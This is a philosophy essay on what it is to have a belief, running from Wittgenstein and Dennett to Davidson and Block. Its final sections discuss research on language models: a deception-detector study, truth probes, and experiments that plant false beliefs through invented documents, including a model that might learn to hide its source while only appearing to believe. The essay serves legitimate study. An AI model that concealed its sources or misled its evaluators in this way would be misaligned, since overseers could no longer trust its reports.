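Some presuppositions last far longer than a conversation. Wittgenstein discussed them in notes from his last years, published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He was responding to Moore, who had claimed to know that he had two hands and that the Earth had existed long before he was born. Wittgenstein thought it odd to say that Moore *knew* these things, because nothing Moore could offer as evidence was more certain than they were. He compared them to the hinges of a door, which have to stay in place if the door is to turn. A historian can ask what year a battle took place only if she takes for granted that the Earth existed then.

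Wittgenstein doubted that we learn such things as separate facts. Children learn to fetch books and sit on chairs, not that books and chairs exist. A child who is told that a man climbed a certain mountain long ago accepts without asking, along with the story, that the mountain was there at the time. These certainties don't have to be permanent, or even true. One of Wittgenstein's examples was that nobody had ever been to the moon, and the first people landed there in the year his book came out.

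Ana's confidence that the station still exists seems to be of this kind. She hasn't considered any evidence for it, and she shows it by walking there. Readers of Wittgenstein disagree about whether such certainties are beliefs. On one reading they are, so some beliefs consist largely in ways of acting and need no stored claim. On the other, they are conditions that must be in place before people can believe, doubt or ask anything, and describing them doesn't explain what believing is. Ordinary speech gives the second reading some support, since it would be strange to remark that Ana believes the station exists unless somebody had suggested that it might not.

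### Where would a shared presupposition be?

It is tempting to say that certainties like these belong to a whole practice, and that people absorb them by joining in. Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science, attacked this idea in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994). He asked where a shared presupposition could be and how one person could pass it to another. His argument goes roughly like this:

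1. If a shared presupposition explains what people do, it must exist somewhere and new members must be able to acquire it.
2. If it exists in the group, over and above the people in it, we have no good account of how it affects any of them.
3. If it exists in each of them, then each must have acquired the same thing.
4. But learners can't observe anyone's presuppositions. They observe what other people say and do, and each of them observes something different.
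5. People with different experiences could acquire different habits that lead to similar conduct.
6. So similar conduct gives us no reason to think that people share a single hidden presupposition.

Train passengers may stand back from the platform edge for different reasons. One does it because her father used to pull her away, another because he once felt the wind of an express, and a third because everyone else does. They would all tell a child to stand back too, but they needn't share anything we could call *the* presupposition that the edge is dangerous. Turner preferred to speak of individual habits, which people keep roughly in line by correcting one another. Similarly, Ramsey and colleagues' small networks produced the same answers about dogs and fish with different connection strengths.

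The argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a presupposition of the practice makes these passengers stand back. It is less of a problem for someone who only wants to describe what they do. The English drive on the left, and nobody thinks this requires one thing that is present in every English driver. We can likewise say that rail travellers take it for granted that stations stay where they are. But this summarises the habits of many people, and to explain why Ana walks to the station we need to look at her own habits.

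### What Ana has ruled out

If her friends are right about her, Ana has ruled out every possibility in which the last train leaves at a time other than 11.40. On Stalnaker's model, that is enough to make the ascription true, and she can do it without a separate representation of the departure time. None of the other ideas about presupposition does away with such representations. Relativity to an audience is compatible with them, and Tancredi and Sharvit start from individual beliefs. The departure time isn't one of the certainties of a practice, because Ana had to get it from a timetable and rail travel would go on in the same way if the last train left at 11.20.

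The model doesn't explain why Ana left the dinner, though. She has ruled out that the train leaves at 11.20 and that her host is wide awake. A single set of possibilities contains both pieces of information, and we can't tell from it which one made her get up. If it was the time of the train, we have to divide her state of mind into parts that can guide her separately, as Lewis divided his. Those parts might each contain hundreds of beliefs, or one might contain little more than the time of the train, and we can't find out which by listing the possibilities she leaves open.

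## The intentional stance

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) defended the claim that a simple thermostat has beliefs, partly to provoke readers who thought such talk was sloppy. On his account, the thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its goal is for the room to be OK. It has no beliefs about other matters, such as who won the battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs.

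McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do or repair it. An engineer who can see how a thermostat works gains little by talking about its beliefs. But when the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was wrong about the water. The cause was a stuck valve, but he could consider these possibilities without knowing how either thermostat measured temperature.

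McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. He listed criteria for judging a whole set of such claims, rather than a single rule for when B(s, p) is true. The beliefs should include obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as the machine observes things, and be as consistent as possible. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need to account for what it does, so we ascribe none to a stone. The sentences belong to our language, and McCarthy didn't assume that the machine stored them.

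The thermostat probably fails his test. If we hear that Ana's host believes the room is too cold, we expect him to shut a window, fetch a jumper or apologise to his guests, depending on what else he believes and wants. When we hear the same about the thermostat, we expect it only to turn on the heating. The two ascriptions share some information, but we learn much more from the one about the host.

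### Three ways to predict

Daniel Dennett had been working on a similar idea since *Intentional Systems* (1971). In *True Believers* (1981), he compares three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's makeup, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will behave as designed. Most people predict what an alarm clock will do this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, this method no longer works and we have to return to the physical stance.

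The third way is the intentional stance. It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Ana's host knows that she stopped to read the timetable on her way to dinner and that she has work in the morning. He assumes that she believes what the timetable says and wants to sleep at home, and he predicts that she will leave soon after eleven.

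Dennett's working rule for the second step, deciding what an agent ought to believe, is to ascribe all the truths that matter to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. This "ought" doesn't imply a duty. Ana could easily have counted how many guests wear glasses, but the number doesn't matter to her, so the host doesn't suppose that she knows it. To ascribe a false belief, we have to explain how the agent came to have it, and the explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. If the timetable was out of date, Ana got her false belief about the train from true beliefs about what was printed on the board. We also begin by assuming that people are perfectly rational and see everything that follows from their beliefs, and then lower our expectations where necessary.

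The stance works on most mammals, on chess computers and, to some extent, on clams, and researchers now test how well it predicts language models. Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. For it to believe p is for p to be among its beliefs on the most predictive interpretation. So he could say that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, if that helped us predict its play.

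Dennett doesn't count everything as a believer. He excludes a lectern, for example, because the stance gives us no predictions about it that we couldn't have made otherwise. We could suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

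But an engineer could say the same about a thermostat, and someone much cleverer than an engineer might say it about us.

### What the Martians would miss

Robert Nozick raised this objection. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do from the movements of particles, without needing to think about our beliefs. If believers are things that one can predict only from the intentional stance, then we are believers for each other but not for the Martians, and whether Ana believes anything depends on who is predicting her behavior.

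Dennett replies that the Martians would be overlooking something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order by moving differently, and so could countless other people, with almost the same effect on the market. Martians who didn't know this would not understand what had happened. Similarly, someone who could describe one spark plug down to the last atom would not understand engines if they didn't know that other kinds of spark plug would work.

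He also imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, saying that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and asking him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after working out the path of every vehicle on the way. To the Martian, the human's success would look like magic.

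This is a good answer to Nozick. We are free to take up the stance or not, but how well it works doesn't depend on us. It is a less good answer to Marta, who thinks Ana has a stored record of the departure time. She can agree that the Martians overlook a pattern and say that the pattern is the *effect* of people's beliefs, as a rash may be the effect of a virus. The Martians' mistake shows that human conduct has a pattern that physics alone would not reveal, but Dennett still has to explain why we should call that pattern belief rather than evidence of belief.

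### Bars and noise

He also has to explain what it is for a pattern to be real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) uses six pictures, which he calls frames. A computer program printed each frame as ten rows of 90 dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white, so that the rows together make five black squares. But he had the program print some of the dots wrong at random, and he varied how many.

Suppose we want to send someone an exact copy of a frame. We can always list the colour of each dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is a single yes or no). Or we can describe the bars and then list the exceptions. If a fraction *f* of the dots are exceptions, Claude Shannon's theory of information gives the length of the shortest possible list, on average, as

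900 × [−*f* log₂ *f* − (1 − *f*) log₂ (1 − *f*)] bits.

| Frame | Noise | Exceptions, on average | Shortest list of them, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

Describing the bars themselves takes a few more bits, but the description of D is still far shorter than 900 bits, and the description of E should still be slightly shorter than 900. In F, where half the dots are wrong, the list of exceptions is as long as the full list of dots, and describing the bars only adds to it. Nobody could tell by looking at F that the program had started with bars.

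Dennett counts a pattern in some data as real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. By this definition, the bars are really there in A to E but not in F. Other creatures might easily see patterns that we can't see at all, and those patterns would be just as real.

In Ana's case, the equivalent of the bars is her belief that the last train leaves at 11.40, together with her desire to catch it. This short description covers her glance at the clock, her goodbyes and her quick walk. It would also have covered many other movements if the street had been icy or her coat had been in another room. It doesn't cover her stopping to admire a cat, which is noise.

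John Conway's Game of Life shows how much shorter such descriptions can be. Each cell of a grid is on or off. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, comes on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. This rule alone makes it possible, in principle, to build a pattern of trillions of cells that plays chess against itself. Anyone could predict the pattern perfectly by applying the rule to every cell for thousands of ticks. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess could instead look for white's best move and be right most of the time.

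McCarthy had used the same game to imagine robots made of Life cells that know all the laws of their world and how it began. They still can't calculate what will happen next in time to act on it, because their calculations take place in that world and run more slowly than it does. He thought that even these robots would have to ascribe beliefs and goals to one another.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity isn't one of its parts; a ring's, for example, is in the empty space in its middle. We can define any number of points like this. One of Dennett's examples is the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is well defined but of no interest. He thinks we should take centres of gravity seriously because they help us describe real forces, and beliefs for a similar reason.

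This shows that a pattern can be real without being a separate thing, but not which real patterns are beliefs. The moon's orbit also has a very short description. Ana's conduct is different because we get its short description by asking what it would make sense for her to do, so the first of Dennett's four steps is more important to the account than the discussion of dots suggests.

### What inner representations explain

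Fodor thinks our everyday predictions work because the brain contains a clean pattern of inner sentences, and that what people do is untidy because of interference between those sentences and behaviour. The six frames were made this way, by a program that drew perfect bars and then added noise. But Dennett thinks many small processes, none of which follows the pattern, can together produce something close to it, especially if evolution or learning has weeded out the arrangements that didn't work. For example, the shape of a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, though the bird doesn't represent them.

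Dennett's view leaves room for inner representations. In *True Believers* he asks what it would take to turn a thermostat into something with beliefs about heat. An ordinary thermostat could control the level of a water tank or the speed of a train just as well if we connected it to one, so it is hard to say that its states are about temperature. Suppose we give it an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. We also teach it enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and we let it choose its fuel and check the weather stripping. All this requires a much more complicated interior, and we can no longer move the device to a train, because it would notice the difference. At that point, he says, we can speak of a representation of its surroundings in its organisation, or implicit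 in it.

He therefore holds that anything as predictable as a person must have a rich inner organisation, and that inner representations may explain why the stance works so well on people. But these representations don't make the ascription true. We conclude that Ana has the belief because we find that she is predictable as someone who has it, and then we may look for states in her, such as a representation of the departure time, that help to explain this. Similarly, a car's engine explains how it can do 100 kilometres an hour, but its speed along the road makes it true that it is doing 100.

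Dennett also explains why beliefs *seem* like stored sentences. He thinks people constantly have to put their desires and beliefs into words that are more exact than the desires and beliefs themselves, as a customer who ordered baked beans would if the waiter asked how many. People do sometimes believe that a particular sentence is true, but he regards this as a special case and a poor guide to other beliefs.

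### The dog and the oak

Donald Davidson also held that to have a belief is to be interpretable as having it, but he was much stricter about what can have beliefs. According to Curry's *Interpretivism and norms* (2020), Davidson thought that what people believe depends on the most charitable interpretation of their behaviour, the one that makes the most sense of them as rational agents. He called the question of prediction "something of a red herring". He also thought that only a creature that can interpret what others say can have beliefs.

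Norman Malcolm had described a case that seems to refute this. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve. It stands with its paws against the oak and barks into the branches, and anyone watching would say it thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson made two points against this. The first is that the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and nothing seems to settle whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. The second is an argument about surprise:

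1. A believer can be surprised to find that things are not as it believed.
2. To be surprised in this way, it has to grasp that what it believed was false.
3. So it has to have the idea of a belief, as something that can be true or false.
4. A creature gets this idea only by communicating with others about a world they share, and finding that they can differ about it.
5. So only creatures that interpret one another's speech have beliefs.

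The first point shows that our words are more precise than anything we could find in the dog. But we can rule out some descriptions. If the dog never treats old trees differently from young ones, we have no reason to mention the tree's age. And the remaining vagueness doesn't make it false that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree rather than behind the shed.

The second argument depends on what surprise requires. If the dog sees the cat in the maple, it will run there instead. It has corrected itself, and it isn't obvious that this required thinking about its earlier belief. Davidson could say that such self-correction isn't real surprise, but then we can doubt that every believer must be capable of real surprise. We can also doubt the fourth step if, as some experiments suggest, infants can keep track of other people's false beliefs before they can talk.

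Dennett has no difficulty with Malcolm's dog, since the ascription correctly predicts where it will bark and how long it will ignore the maple. But he can't draw a sharp line between the dog and simpler things. He is happy to say that some apple trees are cautious about concluding that it is spring, and he reports that an electrician told him lightning wants to find the best way to the ground. He admits that some of these examples are metaphors and some may be frauds. But he thinks sorting the real believers from the rest would be an endless task, and prefers to say that the stance works very well on some things and hardly at all on others.

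### Conduct with the wrong cause

Other critics think some things could be perfectly predictable from the intentional stance without having any beliefs. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. We could predict its answers by treating it as a well-informed person, but Block thought the only intelligence it showed was its programmers'.

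Nobody could build this machine. If there were only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, a 30-turn conversation could go in 10⁹⁰ ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This helps Dennett if he is only claiming that nothing so predictable could have such a simple interior in the actual world. But his claim is about what believing *is*, so it should also hold for machines that are merely possible.

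A defender could accept that Block's machine has beliefs, but few people would find that plausible. Or she could require that a system's success not come from looking up answers that somebody else worked out. The second reply seems better, but she would then have to concede that conduct isn't all that matters.

The concession doesn't help Marta much, however. Block's machine has a separate entry for each conversation, so it has plenty of individual stored items, but it can't use any of them for more than one purpose. The entry with the reply that the last train leaves at 11.40 has no connection with the entry with the advice to leave by 11.20. The machine seems to lack a way of using the same information to answer many different questions, and a map or a network could provide that as well as a list of sentences could.

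In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke described a similar case with a body that looks and moves like a human being's, but that a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer has a vast list that specifies, for every possible history of what happens to the body, what an ordinary person would do next. Peacocke thought it clear that this body has no beliefs, though an interpreter would notice nothing odd.

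Peacocke's example has two unusual features, the distance and the list. The distance doesn't seem to matter much. Ana's legs also move because of signals from elsewhere, and if her brain were on Mars and connected to her body by radio, we would probably say that she still had beliefs, but we would have to count the brain and the body as one system. If the Martian end were an agent with its own plans, we would ascribe the beliefs to that agent, as we would to the man who controlled Rudolfo by radio. If there is only a list on Mars, the case is like Block's machine. Peacocke's case still shows that an interpreter who watches only the body may be wrong about where the believer is, so Dennett needs some way of deciding what belongs to the system before he can ask how predictable it is.

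### The priest and the deacon

Two interpretations of the same person might sometimes work equally well. Dennett illustrates this by returning to the dots. Jones uses the bars to bet on the next dot in a series like frame E, expecting to lose a third of his bets. Brown has noticed some regularity in what Jones takes to be noise, and his more complicated system is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Jones may still make just as much money, because his simpler system lets him place more bets. Dennett concludes that if both get rich, both patterns are real.

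In the same way, Dennett allows that two ways of ascribing beliefs to someone could predict equally well in the long run but disagree about a few important beliefs. He thinks there would then be no further fact about which beliefs the person really has. He says something similar about people who deceive or seem to contradict themselves, which would presumably include Juliet, whose reactions to her students conflict with her stated views. But he doesn't expect two *radically* different interpretations of a human being to be equally good. McCarthy made the same point by comparing interpretation to code-breaking. Nobody proves that a solution is the only one, but a second solution hardly ever turns up unless the message is very short.

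Davidson thought that two good interpretations could differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius, and that if they disagree more than that, at least one must be wrong.

Curry thinks both of them underestimate how often beliefs depend on the interpreter. In his example, a priest and a deacon discuss a parishioner who goes to mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but has said at Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". They agree about everything she thinks, feels and does. The priest regards taking part in the life of the church as the surest sign of belief, so he says she believes in the resurrection. The deacon thinks the faithful accept what their pastors teach, so he says she doesn't.

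If a priest says that a parishioner believes in the resurrection and a deacon disagrees, Davidson would say that one of them is mistaken. Dennett would ask which of them better predicts his parishioners. Bruno Mölder would ask which of them is following their community's standards, though it is unclear whether that community is the parish, the diocese or everyone who ascribes beliefs. Curry denies that there is any such fixed norm. People ascribe beliefs to predict others, but also to judge them, keep them in line and manage their own reputations, and there is evidence that how they do so varies between cultures and between groups within a culture. He concludes that the parishioner believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's idea of what that belief involves, but not relative to the deacon's. Similarly, he thinks an object can have one colour for a human and another for a black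 bear without either of them seeing it wrongly.

This seems right about the parishioner, because the two men have nothing left to find out about her. But if each is right by his own standard, they aren't contradicting each other, and it is odd that they go on arguing. Perhaps they disagree about what the church should ask of people before it calls them believers. Curry's view is also less permissive than it sounds. Neither man could truly say that she believes Easter is in October, because she doesn't match anyone's idea of someone who believes that. And Curry thinks that for most beliefs, people differ only slightly in their idea of someone who holds them.

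### How well do we predict each other?

Mark Lance objects that everyday prediction from beliefs is much weaker than Dennett's account requires. In his example of a crowded reception, people rely on manners, habits and social roles instead. Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, distinguishes our skill at understanding people, which is excellent, from the theory philosophers extract from how we talk about it. She thinks the skill doesn't involve sorting someone's mind into separate beliefs, which we do only when we put our understanding into words. A hundred years of research has produced no reliable laws from the theory.

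Dennett accepts that we can't use the stance to predict exactly which shares a trader will buy, or which words a politician will use in a speech. But we overlook how much we can predict with it. If the American secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, we could immediately predict that the president would meet the cabinet, that the secretary would lose his duties during an investigation, and that newspapers would print letters about it. Similarly, we can usually rule out most of a chess opponent's legal moves, though we notice only that the opponent is hard to predict.

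Lance could fairly reply about this example that most of the predictions depend on knowing what presidents and newspapers do, not on what anyone believes. To see what difference belief makes, we need people who have the same habits and roles but different beliefs. Suppose two commuters walk to the station together every morning at eight, and one of them has heard that it is closed today. They will go different ways, which we could not have predicted from what commuters generally do. Dennett says there are cases like this, in which what people do depends on what they believe and not on any other difference between them. Lance's complaint suggests that such cases are rarer than Dennett thinks, but Dennett's account only requires them to be common enough to make one interpretation of a person better than another.

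### Are beliefs fictions?

Some philosophers accept that the pattern is real but doubt that it amounts to having beliefs. In *Mind as Metaphor* (2023), Adam Toon argues that we talk as if people had representations inside them, like notes in a notebook, and that this is a useful fiction. We can tell someone where a town is by saying it is on the heel of Italy, though nobody thinks Italy is a boot. According to Toon, "Ana believes that the last train leaves at 11.40" similarly conveys something true about what Ana is likely to do, through a story about what is inside her that needn't be true.

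Toon and Dennett can agree about everything Ana does and about what is in her head, but they disagree about whether the ascription is literally true. The ascription is a fiction only if it literally means that she has an inner note, and Dennett denies that it means this.

In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Krzysztof Posłajko argues that ordinary speakers treat beliefs as concrete causes of behaviour, and that nothing in nature corresponds to this idea. His anti-realism is minimal because he denies only that beliefs are real in this more demanding sense, and wants everyone to keep talking about them.

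Komorowska-Mach agrees with him that beliefs aren't real in that sense, but doubts that ordinary speakers ever thought they were. People say they have a headache because it is windy without supposing that windiness is an object, and they talk about beliefs without asking how many a person has. She thinks most speakers have no view about whether beliefs are separate things, at least until a philosopher asks them, so everyday talk isn't mistaken about the mind. Curry makes a different objection, that we cite people's beliefs to give their reasons for what they do, not the causes. Posłajko answers that causal language works the same way here as elsewhere.

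Alice's trip to the office seems to favour Posłajko, since we assume that she may have gone because of one belief and not another. But we also say that a branch broke because of the wind and not the snow on it, which distinguishes two causes even though the wind isn't an object in the way that a stone is. So people can take beliefs to be causes, even causes that work separately, without taking them to be countable items.

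A stranger view is that beliefs are fictions that come true. In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici argues that we most basically represent what we are conscious of, and that everything else we believe has its content because we ascribe that content to ourselves. We can make a salt shaker stand for a car by saying that it does, and in the same way we come to believe things by taking ourselves to believe them. This explains how people can believe much more than they are conscious of. But a dog presumably ascribes nothing to itself, so on this view it is hard to see how Malcolm's dog could have a lasting belief about where the cat went.

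### Ana at five past eleven

Ana's host predicted that she would leave soon after eleven, and at five past she was looking for her coat. Other interpretations, such as that she was bored and wanted an excuse, would also have predicted this, but not that she would look so relieved to see the lights of the train. The belief that the train leaves at 11.40 is part of the interpretation that best predicts all of this, so on Dennett's account she has it. Davidson would agree, because Ana can talk and can understand others. The priest and the deacon would agree too, since they probably share the same idea of what it is to believe something about a train. None of them would need to know whether her head contains a separate record of the time.

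Marta can still ask whether Ana left because of the train or because her host looked tired. If either belief alone would have been enough, both interpretations predict the same thing, and Dennett would have to say there may be no fact about which belief moved her. Marta thinks there is such a fact, and that it depends on what happened inside Ana when she got up.

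## Language models judged by each account

Suppose Ana had asked a chatbot about the last train instead of reading the timetable, and it had answered "11.40". A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that calculates how likely each word is to come next in a text. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model rates "Louisiana" as very likely and "aardvark" as very unlikely. To write an answer, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and calculates again.

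The calculation depends on the model's weights, a huge collection of numbers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two phases of training. Developers first adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting human-written text, then adjust them again so that it gives the kind of answers people prefer. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

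Many people would say that the chatbot thinks the train leaves at 11.40. To decide whether they are right, we first have to know what "the chatbot" refers to.

### The network, the conversation and the character

When someone says that a language model believes something, "the language model" could refer to the trained network, which is the same set of weights in every conversation. It could also refer to the network together with the text it has received and produced so far in one conversation, or to the character whose words the network is producing, usually a helpful assistant but sometimes a pirate or a detective.

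Suppose Ana pastes tonight's train timetable into a chat and asks when the last train leaves. The model answers "11.40" and can work out when she has to leave. In somebody else's conversation, the same network gives no time or a wrong one. So "it believes the last train leaves at 11.40" may be true of Ana's conversation but false of the network. If she then asks it to play a 1925 stationmaster who is sure the last train leaves at nine, the character has a different belief.

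A real experiment raises the same problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then answered questions about itself as Qwen. The researchers found it very difficult to make Gemini stop without convincing evidence or prompts designed to break its instructions. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They concluded that the original instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so it wasn't lying.

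That conclusion is plausible if the believer is the conversation, but less so if it is the network, which would have identified itself as Gemini in other conversations that day. In either case, the character Qwen believes it is Qwen, just as Sherlock Holmes believes he lives in Baker Street.

Conversations that start the same way can diverge. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave two models questions such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease. They used 30 cases in each of three subject areas. For each case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning and asked it for a probability five separate times after each piece, which gave 750 probabilities per model and subject area. Typically, about half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer.

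If we ascribe beliefs to the network, we therefore have to say it has no settled view about many of these patients, or take some sort of average. We can say that one conversation is more confident than another if we ascribe beliefs to conversations instead. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have settled which is the believer, but they expect it will sometimes be useful to distinguish conversations from the network.

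### Probes

On Fodor's theory, a system believes something only if it has an inner representation of it that plays the right role. We can hardly look for such a representation in a person, but researchers can read every number in a language model's calculation, change some of them and run it again.

Some critics think there is no point in looking for beliefs in a language model, because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and people track the truth about many things because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a network predict text.

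They also had a practical reason for looking inside language models. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose one and offering them a dollar if it happens. In 2024, it was unclear what an equivalent reward for a language model would be.

The usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's internal activity. As a model processes a sentence, each stage of the calculation produces a long list of numbers, h₁ to hₙ. The probe receives these numbers but not the sentence itself. In the simplest case it calculates

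w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

and classifies the sentence as true if the total is above zero. Researchers choose the values of w and b that best separate sentences they know to be true from sentences they know to be false, and then try the probe on new sentences. This is a bit like trying to tell from a brain scan whether someone believes what she has just read.

A successful probe has found something that correlates with truth, but that may not be what the model takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation is "belief-like". A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

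The first is *accuracy*. On questions the model ought to get right, the probe should mostly show that the model represents the truth. But in any practical set of test sentences, many other properties go together with truth, such as being easy to check online or accepted by most Westerners. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did very well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but none of their sentences contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

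The second is *coherence*. If a model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim shouldn't change whether the model represents it as true. Burns and colleagues built a probe around this idea in 2022, without needing to know which sentences were true. But a coherent representation might track what is true in an imagined world, such as that of a detective novel, or what some group of people believes. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this probe also performed badly on negated sentences.

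*Uniformity*, the third standard, means that the representation works the same way for cities, numbers and people's characters, so that we can use the probe on subjects where we don't know the answers. Early evidence was discouraging, because in 2023 Marks and Tegmark found that the numbers separating true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative statements. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our convenience, since a model might track truth in a piecemeal way that is hard for us to read. Uniformity isn't enough by itself either, because a network might use the same code on every subject for whether a sentence is in the past tense.

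The last standard, *use*, requires the model's output to depend on the representation in the way that conduct depends on belief. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If we change its internal activity so that it represents "Umbrellas keep people dry" as false, and it then recommends a newspaper, that is some evidence of use. However, networks also use many representations that aren't beliefs. Changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make the model more likely to continue with "is" than with "are", but that wouldn't be a change in belief. It is also hard to say in advance what would count as appropriate use of a belief, because a model trying to mislead us would need true beliefs as much as an honest one.

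A representation that met all four standards would be strong evidence that a model distinguishes what it takes to be true from what it doesn't. But the probe detects a mark of truth while the network is processing a particular sentence, and the same kind of mark would appear for countless other sentences. The mark might correspond to being in Fodor's "belief box". Marta also wants to know whether the network keeps a separate record of each fact while it is processing something else. The mark wouldn't show that, and neither do the temporary patterns in Ramsey and colleagues' small networks.

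### Facts that researchers put there

We can test these methods more strictly if we know where a belief came from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models believe 24 false claims. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as a withdrawn application to join an international group. Others were about earlier events or were plausible technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The hardest were blatantly false, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law rather than an inverse square law.

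The study compared three methods. The first stated the claim as convincingly as possible in the prompt. The second edited the weights thought to connect a subject with a fact. The third trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They then looked for three signs of belief. A model that believes a claim should use it on related questions, keep asserting it when challenged, and represent it internally as it represents things it learned in the usual way. For example, if a model believes that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, this should affect the program it writes for a smart oven and its estimate of what bakeries spend on maintenance.

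Prompted models and models trained on invented documents both passed the first test for most claims, but only those trained on documents did well on the second. When the researchers told a model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, the prompted model often gave up the claim, while the model trained on documents usually kept it. The model trained on documents also usually kept the claim through four rounds of debate with another model. Having a model reason for longer before answering didn't reliably help it find the error. For example, one model noted that 350°F was the common advice but still answered 450°F.

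The internal evidence was less clear. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true, whether they came from documents or a prompt. By that test alone, we would credit the prompted model with beliefs that it abandons as soon as someone objects. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that the model may not disbelieve a claim just because the probe can identify it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text, and the probe may have detected traces of that.

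Editing particular weights worked badly, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the others. This is only weak evidence against the view that a network keeps each belief as a separate item. We might expect changing such an item to change everything that depended on it, but the editing method may have missed the items. The method also accepts only single sentences, so the researchers had to break each complicated claim into pieces.

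Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the effect of training on documents. They trained a model on documents about thousands of invented facts, putting each fact in a special tag before its document. Then they put a new fact in the tag and asked the model questions. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model relied on the fact and never mentioned the tag, because a phrase like "the provided facts state that..." suggests that the model is only going along with what it has read. On simple questions, the model met this test 9 per cent of the time before the training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

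The new beliefs were still weaker than those implanted by training on documents about a single fact, and the model gave them up more often when a user pushed back. So Sutradhar and Roger added a training stage that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. Its scores rose, but they point out that this training makes the scores harder to trust. A model could learn to stop mentioning the source without treating the fact any differently. It would be like Lance's "Clinton", who says and does whatever makes him look like a believer.

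Sutradhar and Roger therefore also used a method that translates a network's intermediate activity into words. While the original model processed a false fact in the tag, the translation often included words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained models, these words appeared about as rarely as they do with true facts. This is some evidence that the trained models weren't internally treating their own statements as false, though the absence of one sign of disbelief doesn't establish belief. Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean only that a model behaves as if it believes.

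### One number behind sixteen answers

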